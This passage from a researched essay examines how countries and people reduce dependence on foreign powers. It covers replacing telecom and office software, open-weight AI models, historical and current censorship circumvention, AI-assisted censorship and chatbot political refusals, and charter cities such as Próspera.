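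Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could cover about 39.5 per cent of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC has since repaid the loan from an auction of radio frequencies.

The work has been slow. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by mid-June 2026 companies had finished the work for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 per cent. Most had been due to finish by 8 May, and the FCC gave extensions to many of the rest. About 35 per cent of the companies that sent recent updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share of six months earlier. Others were short of workers, held up by bad weather or waiting for permits.

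Britain gave its operators more time but made them pay. In July 2020, after American sanctions had cut Huawei off from many advanced chips, the government told operators to stop buying the company's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected their decisions on Huawei that year to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. They later extended the deadline for removing Huawei from the most sensitive part of the networks to the end of 2023, but BT, the largest operator, still missed it.

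A country could move its software to a new AI supplier much faster than it could replace telephone equipment on thousands of masts. But telephone equipment follows international standards, and Ericsson and Nokia were ready to sell replacements, while another seller of the most advanced AI chips is much harder to find. The American experience also suggests that governments should distrust the first estimate and have the money ready before they set a deadline.

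### Leaving Microsoft

The International Criminal Court had a more urgent reason to switch. The United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and he reported losing access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denies cutting him off, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*.

That October the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative (Heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*). Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* puts the number of workstations at about 1,800. By late September 2026 the Court was using openDesk instead of Microsoft, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt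 met Microsoft* (2026). The move took less than a year, though it may not be complete. In October officials were still worried about the Court's reliance on Microsoft products and related systems, according to Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC*.

The full cost of the International Criminal Court's move away from American IT services is unknown, partly because the Court keeps most of its protective measures secret, as Middle East Eye reports. Its draft budget for 2027 sets aside more than €1 million to keep its computer systems running, including by leaving American services, and €140,000 for advice on the move. Member states have also let it draw on a €10 million emergency fund. These figures come from the Russian news agency TASS, as cited in CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). A million euros is only about €560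 per workstation, but it covers a single year and probably leaves out much of the staff's time.

A European supplier is not necessarily safe from American pressure either. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and secure email company, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court in September 2026 as suppliers worried about sanctions (CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026)). The Court also paid its staff months in advance in case it lost access to its bank accounts, a problem that new office software could not solve.

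On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. American companies have six months to end their ties with it, according to *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026). But the government issued four licences that allow some dealings to continue. The broadest expires on 7 April 2027, and another covers computing and cloud services (*U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, National Law Review).

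Peter Harrell, a sanctions expert at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, thinks the United States allowed email, web hosting and video calls to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American suppliers. If he is right, the threat of exit put some pressure on an AI power even though most European customers had stayed, and the chance that much bigger customers would follow the Court mattered more than the Court's own departure.

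The north German state of Schleswig-Holstein began replacing its Microsoft software without an emergency forcing it to. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system in about six months. By December it had replaced Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, which is free, on almost 80 per cent of its office computers outside the tax administration. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on the change. On those figures, the savings would cover the spending in about seven months.

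These are the state's own figures. Staff complained about email problems during the move, and many of the remaining computers still needed Microsoft because of specialised programs. A switch also may not last. Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to the free operating system Linux, then voted in 2017 to go back to Windows.

In a more ambitious project, the Dutch government is developing a replacement for Microsoft's operating system, office programs and cloud services, with trials in eight municipalities and a first stable version due at the end of 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*). Office software is still one of the easiest things to replace, because good free versions have existed for years and run on ordinary computers, whereas advanced AI needs far more expensive hardware.

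### How governments raise or lower the cost

The United States wants other countries to buy all the layers together. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete AI packages. Groups of companies would offer chips, cloud services, models, security and applications as a package, and American loans and diplomacy would help sell it. In October the department asked industry how the programme should work. Some of the largest projects, such as the American-backed data centres in the United Arab Emirates, began before the order.

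An AI package may be cheap and convenient to buy but expensive to leave. Suppose a package has five layers, and each costs $300 million to replace. A country that bought the layers separately could replace only the one it disliked, for $300 million. If the layers work only with one another, the country would have to replace all five at once, for $1.5 billion. A buyer can guard against this by insisting on common data formats and on the right to run other companies' models.

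China competes mainly with cheap models. According to a think-tank report quoted by Fried, at least seven Chinese developers have formidable systems, which they either let anyone download for themselves or sell online at prices meant to undercut the Americans. China has more trouble supplying chips abroad, because it struggles to make enough for its home market and the United States objects when others buy them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

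The European Union has tried to make switching cheaper by law. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to leave with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that is technically unfeasible. It must hand over the customer's data in a usable format, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

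The Act makes it cheaper to leave a cloud company, although customers with fixed-term contracts may still have to pay a penalty for leaving early. However, it cannot create new suppliers. According to Cybernews, Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, so a customer who leaves one may well end up with another. Switching between them helps with prices but gives no protection against the American government, since all three are American companies.

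Europe therefore also wants more computers of its own. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for four very large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The data centres would free European users from American cloud companies, but most of the chips would presumably come from Nvidia, so those users would still depend on American hardware.

Alex Karp, who runs the American software company Palantir, objects that governments may gain only an illusion of sovereignty by excluding foreign suppliers, while their armies end up with worse tools. Palantir sells software to governments, so he has an obvious interest. But the decision rule supports part of his point, because *g* can be negative. If the domestic product is worse, a country that switches to it gives up quality for safety from a cut-off, and it should ask how much that safety is worth.

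### Downloading a model

An open-weight model looks like a cheap way to leave a supplier, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a country already has. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski points to Kimi K2.6, a free model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI that briefly topped a ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. Countries can also adapt such models to languages that the big companies neglect. For example, a research group in Montreal has trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages.

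In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average. A tax office or school could easily manage with that delay, but a cyber-defence agency facing an attacker with the newest model might not. The lag stays short only if developers keep publishing new models. If they stopped, a country that relied on downloads would be about 28 months behind after two years.

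The country would also need chips to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes, more memory than a single leading chip has. Suppose a server with eight chips can hold the model and answer 500 people at once. If 1 per cent of a country's 10 million people use it at the same moment, the country needs 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. At $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that comes to $80 million. A small, rich country could afford that, but it would still depend on a chip supplier.

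A country that can run and adapt other people's models but not train its own depends on someone else for each big improvement. It must fix faults itself if the developer loses interest. It also inherits the developer's training choices, including political ones. Nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

Models from outside the United States and China reduce some of these problems. The French company Mistral publishes some of its models. Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and covers more than 1,000 languages. Its developers at Swiss public institutions published the training data and methods as well as the parameters, so outsiders can check how it was made. Apertus is much less capable than the best American and Chinese models, but it could keep basic services running if both powers cut off a country's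 access to theirs.

### Sharing the cost

Few middle powers could pay for a full alternative alone. García-Herrero and Dutta compared seven economies on what they could produce and how well they could regulate it. They found that few economies outside the two AI powers were strong in both. The European Union and India were strong on rules but weak on production, while Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was weak on rules. They therefore propose that each member of a coalition contribute what it does best to a shared AI stack.

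EuroHPC, through which the European Union and other European countries buy supercomputers together, is the closest existing example of a shared emergency reserve of computers. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC shows that governments can share expensive computers, but they have not tested it in an emergency.

A shared reserve, like insurance, costs each member least if only a few need it at once. Suppose twenty countries share 10,000 chips and each would need 5,000 in an emergency. The reserve could fully support two countries at a time. But in June 2026 Anthropic's customers everywhere lost the two models at the same time. If all twenty countries were cut off together, an equal split would give each 500 chips, a tenth of what it needed, so they would have to agree in advance whose hospitals had priority.

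Even a reserve of American chips would be useful after an American cut-off, unless the maker had built in a way to disable them. The chips would keep working until they wore out, giving the members a few years to find another supplier.

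## Can ideas still cross borders that people cannot?

During the Cold War, few Soviet citizens could travel to the West, but anyone with a shortwave radio could hear its broadcasts. Shortwave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so a transmitter in Germany could reach Kyiv. The United States ran an official station, Voice of America (VOA), and secretly funded two more in Munich: Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to Eastern Europe, and Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union. Kyiv Post's *Soviet Cold War Operations against RFE/RL Ukrainian Service* cites a secret 1969 CIA report that put the cost of the two Munich stations at over $300 million in almost 20 years.

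Communist governments jammed foreign radio broadcasts by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Powerful jammers bounced noise off the ionosphere to cover whole regions, while smaller ones covered a single city. The city jammers worked better, so people in the countryside could often hear more than people in Moscow.

Jamming took a lot of equipment. Popular Electronics' *Russian Jamming* (1959) counted over 2,500 jamming stations against 85 Voice of America transmitters, or almost 30 per transmitter. People often claim that jamming cost more than the broadcasts, but AIB (2020), a trade association of international broadcasters, calls this a theory.

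The Soviet government also jammed some foreign stations more than others. It did not jam VOA, the BBC or Germany's Deutsche Welle from 1963 to 1968 and from 1973 to 1980, but according to the Cold War Radio Museum it jammed Radio Liberty continuously from March 1953 to November 1988. Radio Liberty reported on the Soviet Union itself, which the government presumably found harder to tolerate than news about America.

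Nobody could run an ordinary survey of the audience, so the Munich stations relied on listeners' letters and interviews with travellers, while communist officials used police informants and secret polls. Johnson (2017), in *To Monitor and Be Monitored*, judges that both sides got reasonably accurate results. *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* describes the first attempt to turn such evidence into national figures, using a computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The simulation estimated that VOA reached 23 per cent of Soviet adults in a week, Radio Liberty 11 per cent and the BBC 5 per cent. Later surveys inside the country gave broadly similar results. After the jamming stopped, Radio Liberty's weekly audience rose to about 35 million.

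These figures show that many people listened, but they don't measure how listening affected them. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) points out that people who tuned in to Radio Liberty almost certainly had different political views from non-listeners to begin with.

### How internet filtering works

A government can interfere at each stage of opening a web page. A device first looks up the site's name in a directory, which returns a numerical address. It then connects to that address, sends the name of the site, and exchanges encrypted data with the site.

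| What the government does | How it works | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers with name look-ups | The directory returns a false address or none | They use a foreign directory over an encrypted connection |
| Blocks addresses | Networks discard anything sent to an address on a list | They go through a computer abroad that is not on the list |
| Inspects traffic | Equipment reads the site's name as the connection opens, or recognises a banned tool by its pattern | They disguise the traffic as ordinary browsing |
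| Shuts the network down | Networks stop carrying traffic to and from other countries | They connect by satellite |

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through an encrypted link to a computer abroad, which fetches web pages for them. The government can see the link but not what passes through it. It can still block the foreign computer's address, or try to recognise VPN traffic by the size and timing of its data. Disguising VPN traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic makes this harder, because a government that blocks everything resembling it also blocks banks and shops.

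Censors accept some of that damage. In 2023 Mingshi Wu and colleagues showed how China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, had begun to block connections that looked completely random, as many disguised ones did. They estimated that the rule would wrongly block about 0.6 per cent of ordinary traffic if China applied it everywhere. The censors reduced the harm by applying it to only about a quarter of connections to certain foreign data centres. A user whose connection fails one time in four may blame the VPN and give up.

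A satellite terminal avoids the country's networks entirely, but as with radio, the government can jam the signal or look for the equipment.

### Access, demand and political effect

Most debates about censorship assume that people want what the government blocks. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this assumption with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already had a way around the Great Firewall and gave about two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to a tool for bypassing it, which normally cost $25 a month.

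In a longer draft of the paper, Chen and Yang (2018) report that only 55 per cent of the students who received access alone activated it, compared with 86 per cent of students given a free subscription to a Chinese video service. About 27 per cent of those who activated the tool hardly used it, and fewer than 5 per cent of its active users regularly read foreign news. At these rates, if 1,000 students got free access, about 550 would activate it, 400 would keep using it, and at most 20 would regularly read foreign news.

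Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news by sending them newsletters about foreign news sites for two months, which made little difference. For the next two months they offered $2.50 for each correct answer to four quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students began to read it, and many carried on after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

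Reading foreign news made these students more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. It also made them more likely to plan to study abroad (exit, in Hirschman's terms) but no more likely to protest (voice). The news did not spread very far. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. These were mostly students at an elite university, and about a quarter of the original sample had dropped out by the final survey, so other Chinese people might respond differently.

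Demand for ways around censorship can also appear suddenly. On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) tracked its users through posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, only people who had got round the firewall could make such posts. The number of daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53 per cent had found a way through. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in a day.

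Most of these people wanted their photographs back, and new Twitter users mainly followed entertainers and athletes. But a VPN gave them access to every blocked site. Twitter sign-ups from China rose more than sixfold that day, and people read blocked Wikipedia pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown and the protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and expect it when a government suddenly blocks something people use daily and cannot easily replace.

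A slow tightening is much safer for the censor. Margaret Roberts argues that China's firewall works mainly by making foreign sites inconvenient, which is enough to keep most people inside it until a crisis (Stanford APARC, *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*). The pandemic was such a crisis. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that people who were following the news closely also came across sensitive material unrelated to the disease (*COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*).

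East Germans had both access to West German television and demand for it, since 85 to 90 per cent of them watched it regularly. Kern and Hainmueller estimated its effect by using differences in reception, because hills and distance cut off most of the Dresden district from the signal. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, as unhappy people may have watched more. If, for example, support for the regime were 0.12 points higher in districts with reception, and the share of people who watch were 60 percentage points higher, then watching would raise support by 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 0.2 points. This assumes that reception affects support only through watching.

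They applied this method to a secret survey of 3,564 young East Germans from the winter of 1988–89. Western television raised support for the regime by 11 to 15 per cent. The main reason seems to be that it was entertaining. Viewers were considerably more satisfied with their leisure, and Western films made life in the East more bearable. Within the Dresden district, people applied for exit visas at a rate of 6.03 per 1,000 residents in counties without reception and 2.82 in counties with at least some.

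In the town of Weissenberg, residents had illegally put up a satellite dish. The mayor and local party leaders asked the government to leave it alone because everyone who had applied for an exit visa had since withdrawn the application. In August 1988 the leadership legalised most private dishes.

The survey covered only young people, and they may not have answered honestly, though dishonesty would distort the result only if it differed between districts. *How did West German TV affect East German protests* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern) found no evidence that Western television helped to spread the protests of 1989.

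Access to foreign ideas therefore doesn't guarantee demand for them, and neither guarantees a political effect. The Beijing students had access but little demand. Instagram's users were keen to use it for other reasons and came across political information by accident. East Germans eagerly watched foreign television and became more content at home. Foreign ideas can also make people more or less likely to leave. News made the Beijing students want to go abroad, while entertainment seems to have made East Germans more willing to stay.

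### Shutdowns and exported filters

In 2026 Iran twice went beyond filtering and shut down almost all internet access, first for about three weeks from 8 January, during mass protests, and then for 88 days from 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours for the second shutdown, the longest national shutdown on record apart from North Korea's permanent isolation. A domestic network kept banking and local messaging apps running, so the government could cut people off from the world without stopping all business.

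The cost of Iran's 88-day internet shutdown is uncertain. Ynetnews gives estimates of $30 million to $40 million a day, while *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (Dovhaniuk, 2026) mentions losses of over $6 million a day. These figures imply a total of between about $500 million and $3.5 billion. Even after the connection returned, users found Instagram and TikTok very hard to reach through VPNs, according to *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026).

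Iran now gives some people better internet access than others. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) cites Freedom House's description of a "two-tier" internet, in which a small group keeps the global connection that most citizens have lost. The government is considering a formal version for groups such as researchers, journalists and entrepreneurs. This would lower the economic cost of the next shutdown and discourage the favoured groups from speaking out, since they could lose their access.

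The satellite service Starlink is the main threat to this system. On 30 September a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely the state would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). For now the state has other means: jamming, false location signals that stop new terminals from working, and raids on sellers (UA.News, *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink*, 2026). Owning a terminal can bring up to two years in prison, or death if the authorities add a charge of espionage. In November Iran announced its own satellite service (Report, *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink*, 2026).

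Russia has concentrated on VPNs. In 2024 it banned advice on getting round its blocks, and Apple removed VPN apps from its Russian store at the regulator's request. Since September 2025 Russians have faced fines of up to 5,000 roubles (about $60) for deliberately searching for material on an official list of extremist content. By October 2025 the regulator said it had blocked 258 VPN services. In February 2026 Russia blocked WhatsApp, which might have caused a gateway effect like Instagram's in China. But the government had already slowed WhatsApp and promoted a state-backed messenger, Max, so people had an easy substitute.

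Governments that cannot build their own internet filters can buy them. In September 2025, journalists and rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company connected with the designers of the Great Firewall. Geedge had supplied filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Western firms have sold such equipment too, and in Pakistan Geedge's software reportedly reused machines from the Canadian company Sandvine.

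Meanwhile, the United States has been cutting its support for sending information across borders. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency that oversees VOA to shrink to the minimum the law requires, and VOA put more than 1,300 employees on leave. The government also tried to end grants to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Radio Free Asia, and the Open Technology Fund, which pays for VPNs in heavily censored countries. The organisations sued and recovered some of the money. Radio Free Asia stopped producing news that October, then resumed a few services in early 2026. VOA's Persian service was still reporting on Iran in October 2026. People who rely on a foreign government's broadcasts can therefore lose them through a budget decision they have no say in.

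### What AI changes

Older filters look for forbidden words, and people get around them with puns and allusions. A language model can be much better at recognising what a writer means. In early 2025 a security researcher found an unprotected Chinese database with 133,000 examples of text for training a model to flag sensitive content. One was a comment built around an old saying, "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which hints at what happens to a ruler's followers when he loses power but contains no word that a simple filter would catch.

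AI may also help censors recognise disguised traffic. Forbes' Russian edition reported in January 2026 that the regulator planned to spend 2.27 billion roubles (about $29 million) that year on filtering with machine learning. VPN developers can use the same techniques to make their disguises more convincing, so it is unclear which side will benefit more.

Machine translation clearly helps the people sending information. Suppose an exile newsroom publishes 50 articles a day of 800 words each, and wants them in 20 languages. That is 800,000 translated words a day, which would take 320 translators if each managed 2,500. A model could do the work for very little money, with a few editors to check the sensitive passages. But the students in Beijing could already read the New York Times in Chinese, and hardly any did until someone gave them a reason.

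Chatbots create a different problem, because people may get their information from a model that its developer has already censored. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, developers should test public chatbots on two sets of questions, one that the model is supposed to refuse and one that it is supposed to answer. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second requirement keeps the chatbot useful, so its users have less reason to look for a foreign one.

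Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models replied, their answers were also shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That may have been an ordinary mistake rather than censorship, but a user would find it hard to tell the difference, whereas someone who reaches a blocked page at least knows that something is missing.

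American models have leanings as well. Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe about 4,000 political figures, then to judge how favourable each description was. The judgements varied with where the model came from and the language of the question. If most of the world used models from two AI poles, people with access to both could compare the answers, if they thought to do so.

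### Knowledge that fits on a memory card

People can also move information without any network. For years, traders in Cuba have sold a weekly collection of about a terabyte of films, television programmes and software, which customers copy from a hard disk. Smugglers bring South Korean dramas into North Korea on memory sticks, although a 2020 law there allows the death penalty for distributing such dramas.

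An open-weight model can travel the same way. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in half a byte, takes up 4 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap memory card and runs offline on a good laptop. It can explain a banned philosophy or a foreign constitution in the user's own language, and no network operator can record the questions. It would have kept working during Iran's internet shutdown, when VPNs did not.

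Owners can try to remove censorship that a model inherited from its developer. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller version, which answered freely at full precision, but some of the refusals came back when they compressed it to take up less memory. People who rely on a laptop usually need the compressed version, so they should test the copy they will use.

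Small models also produce false claims, and they contain no information about events after their training ended. During January's shutdown, an Iranian could have asked one about the 2022 protests, but not about the protests happening nearby. A copy of the English Wikipedia's text takes up roughly 50 gigabytes and also goes out of date, but it lists sources for many of its claims. Someone preparing for a shutdown would do well to keep both a model and a copy of Wikipedia, along with a radio for the news.

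## Can new cities, zones or sea settlements add places to go?

If people have too few jurisdictions to choose from, one answer is to create more. Tiebout's theory depends on there being many communities, but states already claim nearly all the world's land. Anyone who wants to found a new place must therefore persuade a state to give up some of its powers over a small area, or build where no state rules.

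The most common new places are special economic zones, where a government offers firms lower taxes, duty-free imports or simpler rules. The United Nations' trade body counted almost 5,400 in 2019. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed a bolder version, the charter city. A poor country would set aside empty land, and a second country with a good record would guarantee the city's charter and run its institutions, so settlers would not have to trust the host. One of his examples was a Canadian-run city at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Later versions replaced the guarantor with a private company.

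A seastead is a floating settlement, ideally outside any country's waters. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proposed the idea of the network state. Hunter explains in *The Network School in Malaysia's Forest City* that a network state starts as an online community of people with shared values, who then live together at physical sites and eventually bargain with host countries over how to govern the sites.

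| | Courts | Police | Borders | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zone | Usually the host's | The host's | The host's | The host sets special rates |
| Romer's charter city | The guarantor's | The guarantor's | Open to settlers on the charter's terms | The city's own |
| Private charter city (Honduran law of 2013) | Special courts and arbitrators | The zone's own | The host's | The zone's own, within legal limits |
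| Seastead on the high seas | Those of the country whose flag it flies | The same country's | Residents decide who comes aboard | Residents', though their home countries may tax them too |
| Network state | The host's, unless it agrees otherwise | The host's | The host's | The host's |

### Próspera

Honduras adopted Romer's idea in 2011, but he withdrew the next year after the government made a deal with private investors without consulting him. According to the activist site PeaceLink (*Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*), the Supreme Court struck down the law in October 2012. In December Congress removed four of the judges, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution to allow very similar zones, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials.

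The fullest account of the new law is the *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025) of Honduras Próspera Inc., an interested party that later sued over the law. According to the memorial, each zone could write its own regulations, collect its own taxes and run its own police and prisons. Honduras kept control of defence, foreign affairs, elections and passports, and its criminal code still applied unless Congress approved another. Contract and property disputes went to arbitrators, even if the contract never mentioned arbitration (Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera*).

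Honduras also promised that if Congress repealed the law, it would stay in force for existing investors and residents for at least ten years. The company argues that it has 50 years, because Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors that long in one treaty, and another treaty entitles American investors to treatment as good as anyone else's.

Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan, founded the company in 2017. It opened its zone, Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán and later added land near a port on the mainland, bringing the total to 1,027 acres. It planned to earn money from property and from fees for governing, and says it raised more than $166 million. Brimen told La Prensa, in *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*, that the project had about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at its peak.

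Próspera's neighbours disagreed about it. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* reports that people in the fishing village of Crawfish Rock recall thinking it was just another hotel, before they led a campaign against it. They had reason to worry, because the law allowed Honduras to expropriate land to expand a zone. The company replies that it brought running water and school transport to the village, and that 40 per cent of the community depends on it.

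Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law in April 2022. The Intercept (2024) describes a public backlash against a policy that a government tied to drug traffickers had pushed through. The company cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. Both accounts could be right, since voters could have disliked the zones but chosen Castro mainly for other reasons.

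In December 2022 the company took Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, and claimed up to $10.775 billion, about $1,000 for every Honduran. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but this did not stop the cases already under way.

That September the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. The company accuses Castro's government of packing the court, but the judges got their seats through a deal among the three main parties. According to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, they agreed unanimously that the zones were unconstitutional. They split eight to seven only on whether the ruling should apply retroactively. In October police chained the gates of a building in Próspera, and the island's mayor demanded local taxes.

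The company reduced its claim in October 2025. It now wants its rights back or, failing that, $1.63 billion. That sum is the difference between its experts' estimates of what the business would have been worth without the repeal ($1.69 billion) and what it is actually worth ($63.7 million). Some critical accounts, including IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), still quote the older figure.

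Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, is friendlier to investors. He signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, and Honduras was due to rejoin on 16 August, according to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi*. Honduras is still fighting the claim, arguing that its essential security interests are at stake and that Próspera never complied with the zone law. In March the tribunal declined to rule on these objections separately because they overlap with the rest of the case (ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6*, 2026). On 22 September the company proposed talks, and the state's attorney replied that he had to enforce the court's ruling but was willing to listen. Próspera's firms are still operating, but without the legal framework that attracted them.

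The treaty gives the company a strong bargaining position, but it protects only investments, so someone who had moved to Próspera to escape another government could not use it to stay. A zone is a dependable refuge only if the next government can't abolish it, which also means voters can't correct it. Guaranteeing fixed rules for fifty years is therefore a small case of lock-in, even if the rules are good.

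### A cabin off Phuket

Early in 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American Bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small cabin floating off the Thai island of Phuket. Its builders said it was just outside Thailand's 12-nautical-mile territorial waters. In April the Thai navy accused the couple of threatening the country's independence, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy boarded the cabin and towed it ashore.

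Being just outside territorial waters would not have helped them much, because under the law of the sea a coastal state has the exclusive right to authorise artificial islands, and most other structures with an economic purpose, up to 200 nautical miles out. Beyond that, a floating home would probably need to fly a country's flag, because warships may board a vessel that has none. Its residents would then depend on the country that registered it. They would also need somewhere to buy food, see a doctor and shelter from storms.

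### Evicted from Malaysia

Srinivasan tried out his idea at the Network School, which opened in 2024 in Forest City, a half-empty development on artificial islands in the Malaysian state of Johor. Members paid from about $1,500 a month for a shared room, meals, a gym, talks and a place to work. The school had no special legal status, although Srinivasan hoped such communities would one day negotiate one.

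In July 2026 social media users claimed that Network School had helped Israelis enter Malaysia, which bans Israeli passport holders without special approval. Srinivasan denied wrongdoing and halted an expansion worth 500 million ringgit, or $122 million (CNA's *Forest City’s Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold* (2026)). On 21 July Johor's chief minister announced that the school had lost its licence (AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026)).

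Immigration officers found that everyone at the school had valid travel documents. But the authorities closed the school over two breaches of local licensing law, and the students had to leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Crypto boss eyes second act for Malaysia's Forest City*. A Malaysian investor is now considering a new technology campus on the site, with a "Malaysia first" approach.

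A community that begins online can move more easily than one tied to its land, such as Próspera. Soon after the closure, Srinivasan signed an agreement to open a campus in Kazakhstan (Hindustan Times' *Malaysia closes Balaji Srinivasan’s Network School after 2 years*), so the members could stay together. But they will need Kazakhstan's permission to live there, just as they needed Malaysia's.

### Shenzhen, and what most zones achieve

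Emigration helped to create Shenzhen, the most successful zone. In the 1970s many people in Guangdong province risked their lives to reach Hong Kong. According to Ezra Vogel's biography of Deng Xiaoping, local officials raised the problem with Deng in 1977, and he replied that China's policies were to blame and that the army could not solve the problem. In 1980 China opened a special economic zone at Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong. The area had about 300,000 people then and has more than 17 million now.

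Shenzhen changed the rest of China too. In December 1987 it auctioned the right to use a piece of land, although the constitution forbade selling or leasing land. The following April China amended the constitution to allow such transfers. In 1992, after conservatives attacked the reforms, Deng visited Shenzhen to defend them.

The zone could do this because the country's most powerful leader wanted it to succeed. He used it to try out policies he already favoured, and never meant it to test free elections or an independent press. For years, a guarded fence also separated the zone from the rest of China, and Chinese citizens needed a permit to enter.

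Most zones do much less. In 2019 Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of night lights to estimate the growth of 346 zones in 22 developing countries. They found that growth was hard to sustain, that larger zones tended to do better, and that it was difficult to use a zone to move a country into high technology. Night lights are only a rough measure of business activity, and they don't measure freedom.

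### Freedom cities and zones for AI

In 2023 Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. By 2025 a lobby group linked to Próspera was pressing for a law to exempt such cities from some federal regulations. The cities might give Americans more variety within their own country, much as a federation does. But they would have the same president, army and border as the rest of the United States, so a foreigner would still need an American visa.

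Zones for AI have mostly dealt with electricity and building permits. In 2025, Britain began choosing "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get help with planning approval and power connections but British law applies as usual.

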